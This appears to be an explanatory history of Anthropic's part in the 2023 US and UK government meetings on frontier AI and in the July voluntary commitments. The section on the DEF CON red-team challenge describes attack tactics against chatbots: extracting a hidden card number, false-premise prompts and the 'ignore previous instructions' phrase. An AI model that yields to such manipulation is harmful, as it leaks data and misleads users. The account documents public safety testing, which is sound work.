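# Anthropic at the 2023 White House, Senate and Bletchley Park meetings on frontier AI

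## Anthropic and the idea of a frontier developer in early 2023

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco. It makes Claude, a family of large language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to write, answer questions and produce computer code. In 2023 Anthropic took part in several meetings held by the US and UK governments about the risks of the most capable AI systems. These took place at the White House, in the Senate and at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking site in England where the UK held its AI Safety Summit. Anthropic was two years old at the time. Google and Microsoft, which also took part, each had more than a thousand times as many employees.

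### Founders, money and product

Dario Amodei, a physicist by training, was vice president of research at OpenAI, which later released ChatGPT, and led the teams that built its language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. He left at the end of 2020. His sister Daniela, who had run safety and policy there, also left, and AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021) reported that at least nine other OpenAI employees joined them. Anthropic dates its founding to the beginning of 2021. Dario Amodei became chief executive and Daniela Amodei president. The founders made Anthropic a public benefit corporation, which they believed would let them pursue social responsibility as well as profit.

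Accounts of the split differ in emphasis but are broadly compatible. In *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, a 2025 interview at the Council on Foreign Relations (a New York think tank), Amodei said that he and his six future co-founders had come to expect AI of enormous economic and military importance, and felt that OpenAI's leaders did not take seriously the need to build it carefully. He declined to go into detail. Roose (2023), who spent several weeks inside Anthropic for the *New York Times*, reported in *Anthropic's Claude Is Competing With ChatGPT. Even Its Builders Fear AI* that the founders thought OpenAI had become too commercial. Matuschak's notes, *Anthropic AI*, quote a May 2021 *Financial Times* report in which two people familiar with the split traced it to disagreements after Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019.

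Anthropic raised money three times before May 2023. In May 2021 it announced a $124 million round led by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype (Anthropic, 2021). In April 2022 it raised $580 million in a round led by Sam Bankman-Fried, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Roose reports that Bankman-Fried's own share was more than $500 million. FTX collapsed that November. Google then paid $300 million for a stake of roughly 10%. DatacenterDynamics, citing the *Financial Times*, dates the investment to late 2022, and Mollman (2023) reported it in *Fortune* on 4 February 2023, the day after Google announced a partnership with Anthropic. Anthropic also became a Google Cloud customer.

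The three sums total just over $1 billion. By 4 May 2023, the day of the White House meeting, about half of the money Anthropic had raised had come from a man awaiting trial for fraud, and three tenths from a direct competitor. Anthropic raised a further $450 million on 23 May, in a round it said Spark Capital had led. Amazon announced its much larger investment in September.

For comparison, MediaPost's *Google Partners With AI Company Anthropic, Reportedly Makes Financial Investment* put Microsoft's investment in OpenAI at more than $10 billion, over thirty times what Google had paid for its share of Anthropic. The gap in staff was wider. Anthropic had around 40 people in April 2022 and 160 in July 2023, so the number in early May 2023 was between the two, probably nearer 160. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had about 190,000 employees at the end of 2022, and Microsoft had about 221,000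 in the middle of that year. These figures no longer describe Anthropic, which filed in October 2026 to list its shares on Nasdaq (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) put the total it had raised by then at $141 billion.

Anthropic's product was new in May 2023. *Core views on AI safety* (2023), a strategy statement from 8 March, records that the company trained a first version of Claude in spring 2022 and kept it for safety research. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Anthropic opened Claude to customers on 14 March 2023, along with a cheaper, faster version called Claude Instant. *Introducing Claude* (2023) explains that customers had to request access, and could then use the models through a chat page in the developer console or through an API, which lets other software call a model. Most people who used Claude that spring did so through another company's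 product. Search Engine Journal pointed its readers to Quora's chat app Poe, the search engine DuckDuckGo and the note-taking service Notion. Anthropic released Claude 2, with a chat interface like ChatGPT's, in July.

### What makes a model a frontier model

Anthropic's staff, revenue and public recognition gave it no obvious claim to a place alongside Google at government meetings, but officials in 2023 came to consider instead whether a company was a frontier developer. A frontier developer is a company that trains frontier models, or that a government treats as doing so. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time.

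AI companies used the word "frontier" first. Anthropic put it in quotation marks in its March statement and did not define it. In July, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, whose definition covered only models that exceed the best existing ones. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction to the Bletchley Park meeting first published on 25 September, defined frontier AI more broadly, as highly capable general-purpose models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models of the day.

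Under either wording the test is relative, so a company can stop qualifying simply because its rivals improve, and its size does not matter. Few companies pass. Amodei said in 2025 that until recently only three, four or perhaps five companies, all American, could produce frontier models. Governments included more companies. The White House obtained its voluntary commitments of July 2023 (eight pledges on safety, security and trust) from seven companies, which SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, tech giants join White House initiative to address AI risks* (2023) listed as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Whether the first Claude matched the best model of its day is open to doubt, since OpenAI released GPT-4 on the same day. Roose, who tried Claude 2 before its release, found that it worked about as well as ChatGPT and Google's Bard. In practice, a company counted as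 a frontier developer if officials thought it was one or soon would be.

Capability is awkward to write into a rule because nobody knows what a model can do until its developer has trained it. Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, is easier to use because a developer can estimate it beforehand. It also tracks capability fairly well. In 2019 several of Anthropic's future founders worked out "scaling laws", which describe how a model's performance improves predictably as its size, data and compute grow. President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 relied on the link between compute and capability, and required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

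The threshold was six or seven times the compute that Anthropic estimated had gone into the best models of 2023. OpenAI had used about 3 × 10²³ operations to train GPT-3, and Anthropic guessed in March 2023 that the best models of that year had taken some 50 times as much, or about 1.5 × 10²⁵. Anthropic also expected the largest training runs to grow about a thousandfold in five years, or roughly fourfold a year. At that pace, they would cross the threshold in less than a year and a half.

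The arithmetic doesn't account for better algorithms, a limitation Anthropic acknowledged in its own forecast. Amodei said in 2025 that the cost of reaching a given level of ability was falling about fourfold a year. If so, increasingly capable models will fall below a fixed compute threshold. Policy proposals still use compute, including Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), which proposes mandatory outside testing for every model above a compute threshold.

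### Why safety researchers might need frontier models

*Core views on AI safety* explains why Anthropic trains such models at all. It starts from the premises that AI may equal or exceed human performance at most intellectual work within about a decade, and that nobody yet knows how to train very powerful systems to reliably behave well. Anthropic also holds that the range of possible systems and failures is too large to explore by theory alone, so researchers need to experiment on real models.

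Anthropic concedes that experiments on small models could conceivably have been enough for safety research, but it gives several reasons for thinking they are not. Large models differ in kind from small ones and sometimes change suddenly as they grow. The most serious dangers may appear only in systems close to human level. Some safety methods work only on large models, among them Constitutional AI, in which a model learns to follow a written list of principles, and debate, in which models argue against each other so that a person can judge between them. Researchers also need to see how well a method works as models grow. If large models are very dangerous, convincing evidence of that will probably have to come from large models.

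The next step in the argument matters most for Anthropic's existence as a company, because it explains why Anthropic develops its own models. Roose reports that the founders at first considered studying somebody else's. Anthropic argues in a footnote that ordinary access through an API is too shallow, and that interpretability research (working out what the numbers inside a model are doing), fine-tuning and reinforcement learning all require a laboratory to develop models itself. It concludes that the world needs an institution that both works with large models and puts safety first. Such an institution can also build the newest safety methods into products people use.

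The general argument is reasonable, but it supports studying large models more strongly than founding a company to build them. A developer could give outside researchers much deeper access than an API allows, including access to the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The footnote does not discuss this arrangement. Some of Anthropic's own research also does not require frontier models. The same document reports progress on interpretability in small language models and describes Anthropic's plan to study deception by deliberately training it into models too weak to be dangerous. The argument therefore supports having some safety-minded researchers at the frontier, with full access, but does not settle who should employ them.

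### Whether building models earns a hearing

A company could build frontier models to study them without ever speaking to an official. The further claim that building them gets a company a hearing with governments needs its own evidence, because it concerns how officials choose their advisers.

*Core views on AI safety* approaches this idea only when it discusses the worst case. If safe AI turned out to be impossible, Anthropic wrote, its role would be to collect the evidence and "sound the alarm" so that the world's institutions could act. The document does not explain why those institutions would listen to Anthropic. Matuschak complained in *Anthropic - Core Views on AI Safety* that it did not discuss how the company would relate to governments.

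Amodei was more forthcoming at the Council on Foreign Relations. He said that training a model on written principles allows a company to go before Congress and state what those principles are. He also said that when Anthropic's staff test a new model for help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks, they tell national security officials what models can now do. The officials know the likely attackers and Anthropic knows the model, so each has knowledge the other lacks. This is the second claim in practical form, in which early knowledge of a new model makes the company worth hearing. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, made senators a similar offer in December 2023. In his *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum* (2023), he promised to share what the company learned from its own safety policy. Neither man said that a laboratory without a frontier model would go unheard. Amodei was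 also speaking two years after the first invitations, so his account is poor evidence of what the founders intended.

Roose offered another explanation in July 2023. He wrote that the company's preoccupation with safety had given its executives more influence with regulators and lawmakers, and mentioned that Jack Clark, who led its policy work, had been briefing members of Congress on AI risk. Both explanations may be true, but they predict different guest lists. Governments that chose guests for their models would invite every frontier developer, cautious or not, while governments that chose them for a reputation for caution would also invite safety organisations that have no model.

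### The objection that Anthropic speeds up the race

A new competitor at the frontier gives the others a reason to hurry. Anthropic recognized this problem, and wrote in March 2023 that it must make every effort to keep safety-motivated research from accelerating the deployment of dangerous technology. Percy Liang, a computer scientist at Stanford, told Roose that he appreciated the company's commitment but feared that commercial pressure would push it towards bigger and more dangerous models. He thought a developer who truly believed in an existential risk ought to stop. A leaked fundraising document had by then suggested that Anthropic wanted as much as $5 billion to train a model ten times as capable as the best existing ones. Matuschak argued that founders, funders and employees would all gain by going faster, and that Anthropic had not explained why they would resist that incentive.

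Amodei gave Roose three replies. The first was that researchers need powerful models to study the dangers they pose, and that if careful companies never release anything, people will use less safe models. The second was that the advances that make models more dangerous often help make them safer too. Claude, for instance, had to understand language well before it could recognise that it was breaking its own rules. The third was that if everyone with a conscience refused to build AI, only people without one would build it. Roose found the third reply the weakest because it assumes that competition won't change Anthropic's motives.

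All three are reasons for taking part, but none answers the charge that taking part speeds everyone else up. Anthropic's conduct is a better answer. It generally did not publish research aimed at making models more capable, and by Amodei's account it held back the first Claude for about six months, partly to avoid setting off a race, at a real commercial cost. This shows that the company would give something up when it was ahead. But OpenAI released ChatGPT, the race began, and Anthropic joined it four months later, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. A rule of releasing only what others have nearly matched limits the harm a company does by going first. It restrains a company much less once several are level, each with investors to satisfy. Liang's worry has held up in that respect. On Mowshowitz's reading of the 2026 prospectus, Anthropic's core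 business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails.

### Dates of the 2023 meetings

- 4 May: White House meeting of chief executives
- 24 May: meeting with the UK prime minister at Downing Street
- 21 July: voluntary commitments at the White House
- 25 July: hearing of a Senate Judiciary subcommittee
- 13 September: first of the Senate's AI Insight Forums, closed sessions with invited experts
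- 1–2 November: AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park
- 6 December: AI Insight Forum on risk and alignment

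## The White House meeting of 4 May 2023 and why Anthropic was invited

Vice President Kamala Harris met the chief executives of four AI companies at the White House on 4 May 2023 to discuss the risks of their products. They were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, and Sundar Pichai of Google and its parent company, Alphabet. The Spokesman-Review described it as the first White House gathering of major AI chief executives since the release of tools such as ChatGPT. The meeting settled little, but the guest list is notable because officials included Anthropic only seven weeks after the company had opened its first product to customers.

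### In the Roosevelt Room

The administration sent senior people. In its account of the meeting, the White House listed ten officials:

- Kamala Harris, vice president
- Gina Raimondo, secretary of commerce
- Arati Prabhakar, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)
- Jeff Zients, chief of staff
- Bruce Reed, deputy chief of staff
- Mike Donilon, senior adviser
- Jake Sullivan, national security adviser
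- Susan Rice, domestic policy adviser
- Lael Brainard, director of the National Economic Council
- Stuart Delery, White House counsel

President Biden also dropped by. According to MeriTalk's *White House Convenes Tech CEOs, Scolds on AI Responsibility*, he told the executives that AI had "enormous potential and enormous danger", and that he hoped they could "educate us" about what would best protect society. His remarks were useful to Anthropic, which wanted to advise governments.

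Reporters could not attend, and published accounts differ on how long the meeting lasted. The Spokesman-Review reported that it lasted more than an hour, while The Star's *Biden meets Microsoft, Google CEOs on AI dangers* (2023), a Reuters report, gives two hours, starting at 11:45 a.m. The White House did not attribute any remark to a particular executive, so its account does not show what Amodei contributed.

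The White House named three subjects of discussion: the need for companies to be more open about their AI systems with policymakers and the public, the need to be able to evaluate and verify that the systems were safe, secure and effective, and the need for companies to protect them from attackers. Officials also asked the executives to act consistently with two nonbinding documents the administration had already published, the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and the AI Risk Management Framework.

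Both sides agreed that safeguards needed more work, and the executives promised to keep engaging with the administration but accepted no deadline or specific duty. Harris was sterner in public afterwards. In *Statement by the Vice President After Meeting with CEOs*, she said that companies had an "ethical, moral, and legal responsibility" for the safety of their products and that the administration might advance new regulations and support new laws. She also said she looked forward to "follow through and follow up" in the coming weeks. The main follow-up was the voluntary commitments of July.

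The administration had set that tone before the meeting. The invitation, quoted in Reuters' *Google, Microsoft CEOs called to AI meeting at White House* (2023), conveyed Biden's expectation that "companies like yours" would make sure their products were safe before releasing them. In the White House's *Background Press Call on New Artificial Intelligence Announcements* (2023), held the evening before the meeting, a reporter asked whether the administration trusted companies to do so, given the history of social media. Without saying yes, an official replied that many of the companies had made pledges about responsibility and that the administration wanted a conversation about how they would fulfil them.

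### What the administration announced

The White House announced three concrete measures that day in a fact sheet, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New Actions to Promote Responsible AI Innovation* (2023). The National Science Foundation would spend $140 million on seven new AI research institutes, bringing the national total to 25. The Office of Management and Budget would publish draft rules that summer on how federal agencies use AI. Seven AI developers had agreed to let the public test their models in August at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas.

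The government could have taken the first two steps without meeting any chief executive. Only the testing event required anything of Anthropic, and the company had agreed to it before the meeting. The other six developers on the May list were Google, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Stability AI. The White House published two lists of leading AI companies on the day of the meeting, one of four names and one of seven, so some companies that had agreed to let outsiders attack their models were not invited to the Roosevelt Room.

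### The public test at DEF CON

Red-teaming means testing a model by trying to make it do harmful or forbidden things. AI companies already did this privately, but the Generative Red Team Challenge at DEF CON opened it to anyone willing to queue. AI Village, SeedAI and Humane Intelligence organised the event. Mislove (2023), who worked at OSTP, wrote in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* that the office had given technical help with the design.

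By then Meta and Cohere, a Canadian developer of language models, had joined. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* listed eight companies whose models people tested, including Anthropic, and separately mentioned Microsoft as a participant.

The organisers set 21 challenges and tied each to a principle in the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. The challenges included getting a model to reveal a hidden credit card number, make an arithmetic mistake or invent a US law. Players talked to a model and submitted the conversation for grading when they believed they had completed a challenge. The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, record 2,244 players over two and a half days, 17,469 conversations and 6,384 submissions, of which 2,702 were accepted. The slides give an acceptance rate of 45%, although those totals work out at 42%.

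Results by type of failure came out in 2024. ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots’ Weaknesses* reported that graders accepted 76% of submissions for faulty arithmetic, 61% for invented geography and 45% for false statements of law. They also accepted more than half of the submissions aimed at the card number or at administrator rights in a fictitious company's network. Players had much less success getting a model to excuse human rights abuses (20%) or to call one group of people less valuable than another (24%). The well-known trick of telling a model to ignore its previous instructions failed in all 580 attempts. Starting from a false premise worked far better. One player asked about the economic effect of Qatar being the world's largest iron producer, which it is not, and the chatbot described Qatar's large reserves of iron ore.

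Players submitted only conversations that they thought had worked, so these percentages don't measure how often a chatbot fails, such as by getting a sum wrong in the case of the 76%. The 2,702 accepted submissions were about 15% of all conversations. That figure understates the chatbots' weakness, because many people were presumably just trying things out.

The published findings are of interest for chatbots in general, but they don't show whether Claude resisted attack better than its rivals. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), which reproduces parts of the organisers' report, explains that the data did not identify the company behind each model. The models were also not comparable, because some companies supplied research models with little safety training and others supplied a whole system with extra layers of protection.

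Heather Frase of Georgetown University had foreseen another limit, telling O'Brien and Boak (2023), in the Associated Press report *Vice President Kamala Harris is meeting with the chiefs of Google*, that a one-time event might be less thorough than a prolonged audit. The 2024 edition partly addressed that concern. *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024), from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), described it as less flashy, more procedural and intended to simulate a realistic evaluation. Still, all four companies in the Roosevelt Room took part in the 2023 event, and the organisers published their findings. The promise to take part was the only company promise connected with the meeting that outsiders could easily check.

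### The official reason for leaving out Meta

The White House described its guests in almost the same words each time, as four American companies "at the forefront of AI innovation". Officials did not define "forefront". On the press call the night before the meeting, reporters asked about European law, hacking, federal jobs and intellectual property, but not about how the administration had chosen the companies.

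The White House gave a fuller answer when explaining Meta's absence. Mollman (2023), in *The White House on why Mark Zuckerberg wasn’t invited*, quotes an official who had told CNN that the meeting was for firms "currently leading in the space, especially on the consumer-facing product side". Meta owned Facebook and Instagram, and Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, had said "AI" more than 20 times in his opening remarks on an earnings call the week before. But the company was still developing its generative AI products, and its chief technology officer expected to commercialise the technology by December. The official's answer is a reasonable explanation of why Zuckerberg was not invited.

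The size of its audience does little to explain Anthropic's invitation. Claude was still available only on request that spring, and most of the public reached it through other companies' products. Anthropic's *Claude 2* (2023) announced a public website, claude.ai, on 11 July, more than two months after the meeting. The Ticker's *Anthropic debuts artificial intelligence chatbot Claude 2 to public* reported that over 350,000 people had joined the waiting list by then. That was about a third of one per cent of the audience of its main rival, ChatGPT, which Reuters put at more than 100 million monthly users in May.

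Other American AI companies would have ranked ahead of Anthropic by consumer reach. Character.AI, for example, was a Californian start-up that trained its own models and ran a popular site where people chatted with invented characters. The official said "especially", which leaves room for a company that led in some other way. So the answer to CNN may have honestly explained Meta's case without explaining Anthropic's.

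The same White House had also chosen guests by something other than market leadership before. Mollman recalls that in August 2021 it left Tesla, the leading maker of electric cars, out of an event on electric cars. The press secretary pointed out that the guests were the three largest employers of members of the United Auto Workers, a trade union. The official's one sentence is not enough to show whether a comparable consideration affected the May 2023 invitations.

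Tech Newsday's *Biden’s meeting with AI firms displeases ethics experts* (2023) reported critics' complaints that the White House had passed over people who had warned about AI for years and had invited companies with poor ethical records. An official on the press call had said that the administration was also in constant contact with nonprofits and academics. That is a fair reply about consultation in general, but the only outsiders at the 4 May meeting ran companies that sold AI.

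### Six guest lists compared

One meeting with four guests is limited evidence of how officials chose whom to invite. Later occasions provide more, because some companies absent in May took part in them. The table covers the four guests and five other companies on six occasions in 2023.

| Company | White House, 4 May | Downing Street, 24 May | Commitments, 21 July | Frontier Model Forum founders, July | Senate forum, 13 September | Bletchley testing session, 2 November |
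|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | No | No | Yes | No | Unclear | Yes |
| Inflection | No | No | Yes | No | Unclear | Yes |
| Cohere | No | No | No | No | Unclear | No |
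| Stability AI | No | No | No | No | Unclear | No |

Google's row includes its London laboratory, Google DeepMind, whose chief executive went to Downing Street. Cohere and Stability AI signed the White House commitments in a second round in September. They also attended the Bletchley Park summit, but not its closed session on testing.

The Senate column deserves the least weight, because senators may have invited some guests for their fame rather than their work on frontier AI. Fortune (2023) counted almost two dozen guests, including civil rights and labour leaders, and listed Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Bill Gates among the industry's biggest names. Companies themselves chose the members of the Frontier Model Forum, and that column matches the White House list of 4 May exactly. The four companies may already have been a natural group, or they may equally have become one because the White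 House had invited them together.

A general weakness of the comparison is that Anthropic's five confirmed appearances are not five independent judgements that it belonged. Officials in London could read the Washington guest list, and each later host could copy the earlier ones.

### Capability and the timing of releases

Most of the table makes sense if officials wanted the companies with the best models. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each trained large general-purpose models and had released chatbots based on them by the end of March. Those three companies also went to Downing Street, while Microsoft, whose chatbot ran on OpenAI's model, did not.

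Inflection is the most useful comparison because it was also a small, young Californian company that trained its own language models. It released its chatbot, Pi, on 2 May, two days before the White House meeting and too late to have affected the guest list. In July it signed commitments alongside Google. Meta also went from being left out in May to signing in July. It had released a language model, LLaMA, to researchers only in February. On 18 July it released Llama 2 for commercial use, and three days later it joined the commitments. It still had no chatbot of its own for the public, so a consumer product can't explain the change. Llama 2 is a possible explanation, although officials must have been negotiating with Meta before the model's release.

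Officials had little means of knowing which models were best. No government had an AI safety institute in May 2023. Anthropic had called Claude "state-of-the-art" in March, but that was in an announcement to customers. Its published scores mostly compare Claude models with each other. For example, Claude 2 scored 76.5% on the multiple-choice part of the bar exam, against 73.0% for Claude 1.3. Officials more likely relied on a company's reputation and on whether it had a working chatbot, which they could see for themselves.

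Capability also explains Meta's presence in July better than its absence in May. Meta had one of the larger AI research laboratories in the world and a serious language model. If the administration had cared only about who could build such models, Zuckerberg would have had a reasonable claim to an invitation. The best version of the capability explanation therefore adds the condition that a company had to have brought its model to market.

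Nationality also mattered, at least in Washington. The White House invited "American" companies, which ruled out Cohere, based in Toronto, and Stability AI, based in London. Nationality can't have been the only reason for passing over Stability AI, because the British prime minister, who met two companies from San Francisco and one from London, did not invite it to Downing Street either. Stability AI was best known for Stable Diffusion, which makes images, so its absence from both meetings is further evidence that governments were interested in large language models in particular.

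### Money and powerful backers

O'Brien and Boak described the guests as Google, Microsoft and "two influential startups they support". Google had invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI. A cynical reader might conclude that Anthropic was invited because Google backed it.

The main evidence against this view is that Amazon, which ran the world's largest cloud business and was far richer than Anthropic, was not invited. Amazon's big investment in Anthropic came in September, two months after Amazon signed the July commitments, so it cannot explain why either company was included in the earlier meetings. The Downing Street meeting is further evidence against this view, since Microsoft's money did not get Nadella into it. There is also no sign that Google asked the White House to include Anthropic. Google might well have preferred to attend without it.

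Anthropic's model is a better explanation of the invitation than its wealth. Money surely mattered indirectly, because training a large model is expensive and Anthropic, with a billion dollars, could afford it. Inflection also raised $1.3 billion in June 2023, a few weeks before it signed the commitments. But if officials had invited companies for their wealth, they would have started with Meta and Amazon. Silicon UK (2023) put Anthropic's valuation that July at $4.1 billion, which is substantial for a start-up but tiny compared with Meta's.

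### A reputation for caution

Anthropic talked about danger more than its competitors did, and Roose reported that this had won it influence in Washington. It was an obvious fit for a meeting about risk. Amodei could tell officials that their worries were reasonable, which would have been awkward for an executive with a large advertising business to protect.

But if the administration had chosen guests for their caution, it would have invited some cautious people who did not sell AI, and it invited none. Anthropic's worries were also probably not the ones on the agenda. When asked on the press call what risks concerned the administration, an official listed safety and security, from self-driving cars to cyberattacks, then bias in housing and employment, surveillance, deepfakes and lost jobs. Anthropic's March statement was mostly about very powerful future systems that nobody knows how to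 control. The two overlap on little besides security, although the White House's account of the meeting mentioned "potential" as well as current risks.

By July, when Inflection, Meta and Amazon signed, companies clearly did not need a special reputation for caution to be included. Such a reputation could still have helped Anthropic in May, when the list was short and the company's product was weeks old. A staff member choosing one more small laboratory would naturally think of the one that often talked about safety. This explanation is plausible, but nobody involved in drawing up the list has publicly confirmed or denied it.

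### Ties to officials

The administration already knew Anthropic. In 2022 the U.S. Department of Commerce named 27 people, including Anthropic's Jack Clark, to a new committee that would advise the president on AI. The committee first met on 4 May 2022, exactly a year before the White House meeting. Anthropic had no product in May 2022, so Clark's seat is good evidence that the company could get a formal hearing in Washington through an individual's expertise.

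The committee seat is a weaker explanation for the 2023 invitation. The White House invited Google and Microsoft, which had people on the committee, but not Amazon, Nvidia, IBM or Salesforce, which did too. It also invited OpenAI, which had no one on the committee.

Another set of ties ran through Open Philanthropy, a foundation that the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, mainly fund, and that has long worried about catastrophic risks from AI. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) set out the connections:

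- Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021.
- Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the foundation's work on AI governance, sat on Anthropic's board.
- Holden Karnofsky, its former chief executive, was married to Daniela Amodei and had once shared a home with Dario Amodei.

The foundation also paid for much of the research on AI policy in Washington. It supplied almost all the money for CSET, the Georgetown centre. CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, held senior posts in the Biden White House, where he hired a CSET colleague, Ben Buchanan, to help shape AI policy, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Buchanan told the paper that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. Open Philanthropy's spokesman denied that financial interest motivated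 the foundation or the people it funded.

These ties are close, and a reader may reasonably find them uncomfortable, but they are not enough to show why Anthropic was invited. Matheny left the White House in June 2022, eleven months before the meeting, and joined the outside trust that helps choose Anthropic's directors in September 2023, four months after it. Neither he nor Buchanan is listed among the ten officials who attended. The Examiner's documents concern how Matheny hired Buchanan and do not address the invitation.

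OpenAI had similar links. Open Philanthropy had given it $30 million in 2017, and Altman had led an investment in Moskovitz's software company. If the network favoured companies, it had reason to favour both start-ups, though OpenAI hardly needed the help because ChatGPT was already getting wide press coverage.

Officials' later careers are even weaker evidence. The Daily Beast's *Biden Staffers Find Powerful New Home to Keep Up Fight Against Trump* reports that Buchanan advises Anthropic and that two other former White House officials, Tarun Chhabra and Elizabeth Kelly, work there. The Revolving Door Project, which tracks officials who move into industry, counts 14 people who went from the Biden administration to the company. These moves came after the events of 2023 and may reflect earlier sympathies, but they can't show that those sympathies led to an invitation.

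The British government invited Anthropic to a meeting three weeks later, which is some evidence that connections in Washington don't explain the White House invitation. But Politico also reported that researchers linked to effective altruism, the philanthropic movement close to Open Philanthropy, had come to dominate British work on regulating advanced AI. The same network could therefore have helped Anthropic get invited in both capitals, and the guest lists alone can't rule this out.

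### The simplest account of the invitation

The 4 May guest list can be explained without reference to personal connections or reputation. The companies invited were American and, by the end of March 2023, had made a general-purpose AI assistant at or near the best available to customers. OpenAI had ChatGPT, Microsoft had its Bing chatbot, Google had opened Bard to the public that month, and Anthropic had Claude. Meta and Amazon had no such assistant, Inflection's came in May, and Cohere and Stability AI were foreign. Character.AI is harder to exclude on these criteria, but officials could have set it aside as entertainment.

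On this reading, what the official told CNN was also partly accurate. "Product" was the important word, and "consumer-facing" was true of three of the four guests.

For now, the simplest explanation for Anthropic's invitation is that it had a strong model on the market. All four invited companies fit that criterion, but this doesn't prove that anyone applied it. The White House has not explained who drew up the list, which other companies it considered, or whether Anthropic asked to come. Staff emails from April 2023 might answer these questions, and they might show that Clark's contacts or the company's talk of safety made the difference. If the simplest explanation is right, timing mattered a good deal, because Amodei would have had a weaker claim to an invitation if Anthropic had still been holding Claude back in the spring of 2023, as it had in 2022.

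## The July 2023 voluntary commitments and how far Anthropic kept them

Amodei returned to the White House on 21 July 2023, eleven weeks after the meeting in the Roosevelt Room. That day Anthropic and six other companies made eight promises about how they would test, protect and describe their AI models. According to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Meta and other tech firms sign onto White House AI commitments*, only Anthropic and Inflection sent the chief executive of the whole company. OpenAI sent its president, Greg Brockman, and Amazon sent the head of its cloud business, Adam Selipsky.

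AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), an archived copy of the White House fact sheet, describes some of the preparation. After the May meeting, the companies asked for another on cybersecurity, and the White House held it. Officials also consulted 20 other governments about the commitments, including the UK's, which was planning its own summit.

The companies faced no penalty for breaking the promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody set up a way to monitor compliance. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), which contains the full text, describes the promises as "only a first step" towards binding obligations. The companies intended to keep them until regulations "covering substantially the same issues" came into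 force, so the promises did not expire when Biden left office. It is unclear who decides when a new law covers enough of the same issues.

### Which models the promises covered

A scope clause limited five of the eight commitments to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". These five covered red-teaming, weight security, rewards for finding flaws, watermarking and public reporting. The White House listed GPT-4, Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2 and Amazon's Titan, along with OpenAI's DALL-E 2 for images, as examples of released models that a new one would have to surpass.

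In May, officials had described Anthropic as at the forefront of AI without explaining what they meant. In July, they listed its model alongside GPT-4 in an official document, ten days after Anthropic released it. Inflection and Meta also signed the commitments, but none of their models were listed. Meta had released Llama 2 only three days earlier, which may have been too late for the drafters to include it.

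The list doesn't rank the models. A new model had to be more powerful than all of them, so only the strongest one determined the threshold, and the drafters may not have thought Claude 2 came close to that model. Still, they treated Claude 2 as a sensible point of comparison, which is about as close as the US government came that summer to certifying Anthropic as a frontier developer.

The clause excluded Claude 2 and every other model then on the market, so on the day Anthropic signed, those five commitments required nothing of it for the products it was already selling. The word "current" was also ambiguous. If it meant July 2023, the clause would cover every later model stronger than GPT-4. If it meant the date of each new release, a company whose new models never surpassed the strongest one available would never have a model in scope. The named examples favour the July 2023 reading, but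 the document doesn't settle the matter.

On 12 September, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) announced a second round of signatories: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Few of them were likely to build a model more powerful than GPT-4, so the July wording would have required little of most of them. The new text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), instead covered any model more powerful than the signatory's own most advanced one.

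The difference mattered to Anthropic only if it released a new Claude stronger than Claude 2 but weaker than GPT-4, which the September clause covered but the July one did not. Neither September document states whether the new wording also applied to the original seven companies. Under both versions, those five commitments did not apply to a cheaper model weaker than the company's best, such as Claude Instant, which Anthropic had already released.

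The September text also added qualifications. Companies would share information only in ways consistent with privacy law, other regulations and their contracts. They would test for each listed danger "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". The qualification on testing is reasonable for a company like Adobe, whose image generator is unlikely to help anyone make a biological weapon, but it lets the developer judge what is relevant.

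### What each commitment asked of Anthropic

Red-teaming came first. Anthropic promised to test each major new model in scope, using its own staff and independent experts. The tests had to give significant attention to five areas:

- biological, chemical and radiological weapons
- hacking
- the model's use of tools, including control of physical systems
- its ability to copy itself
- bias and other harms to society

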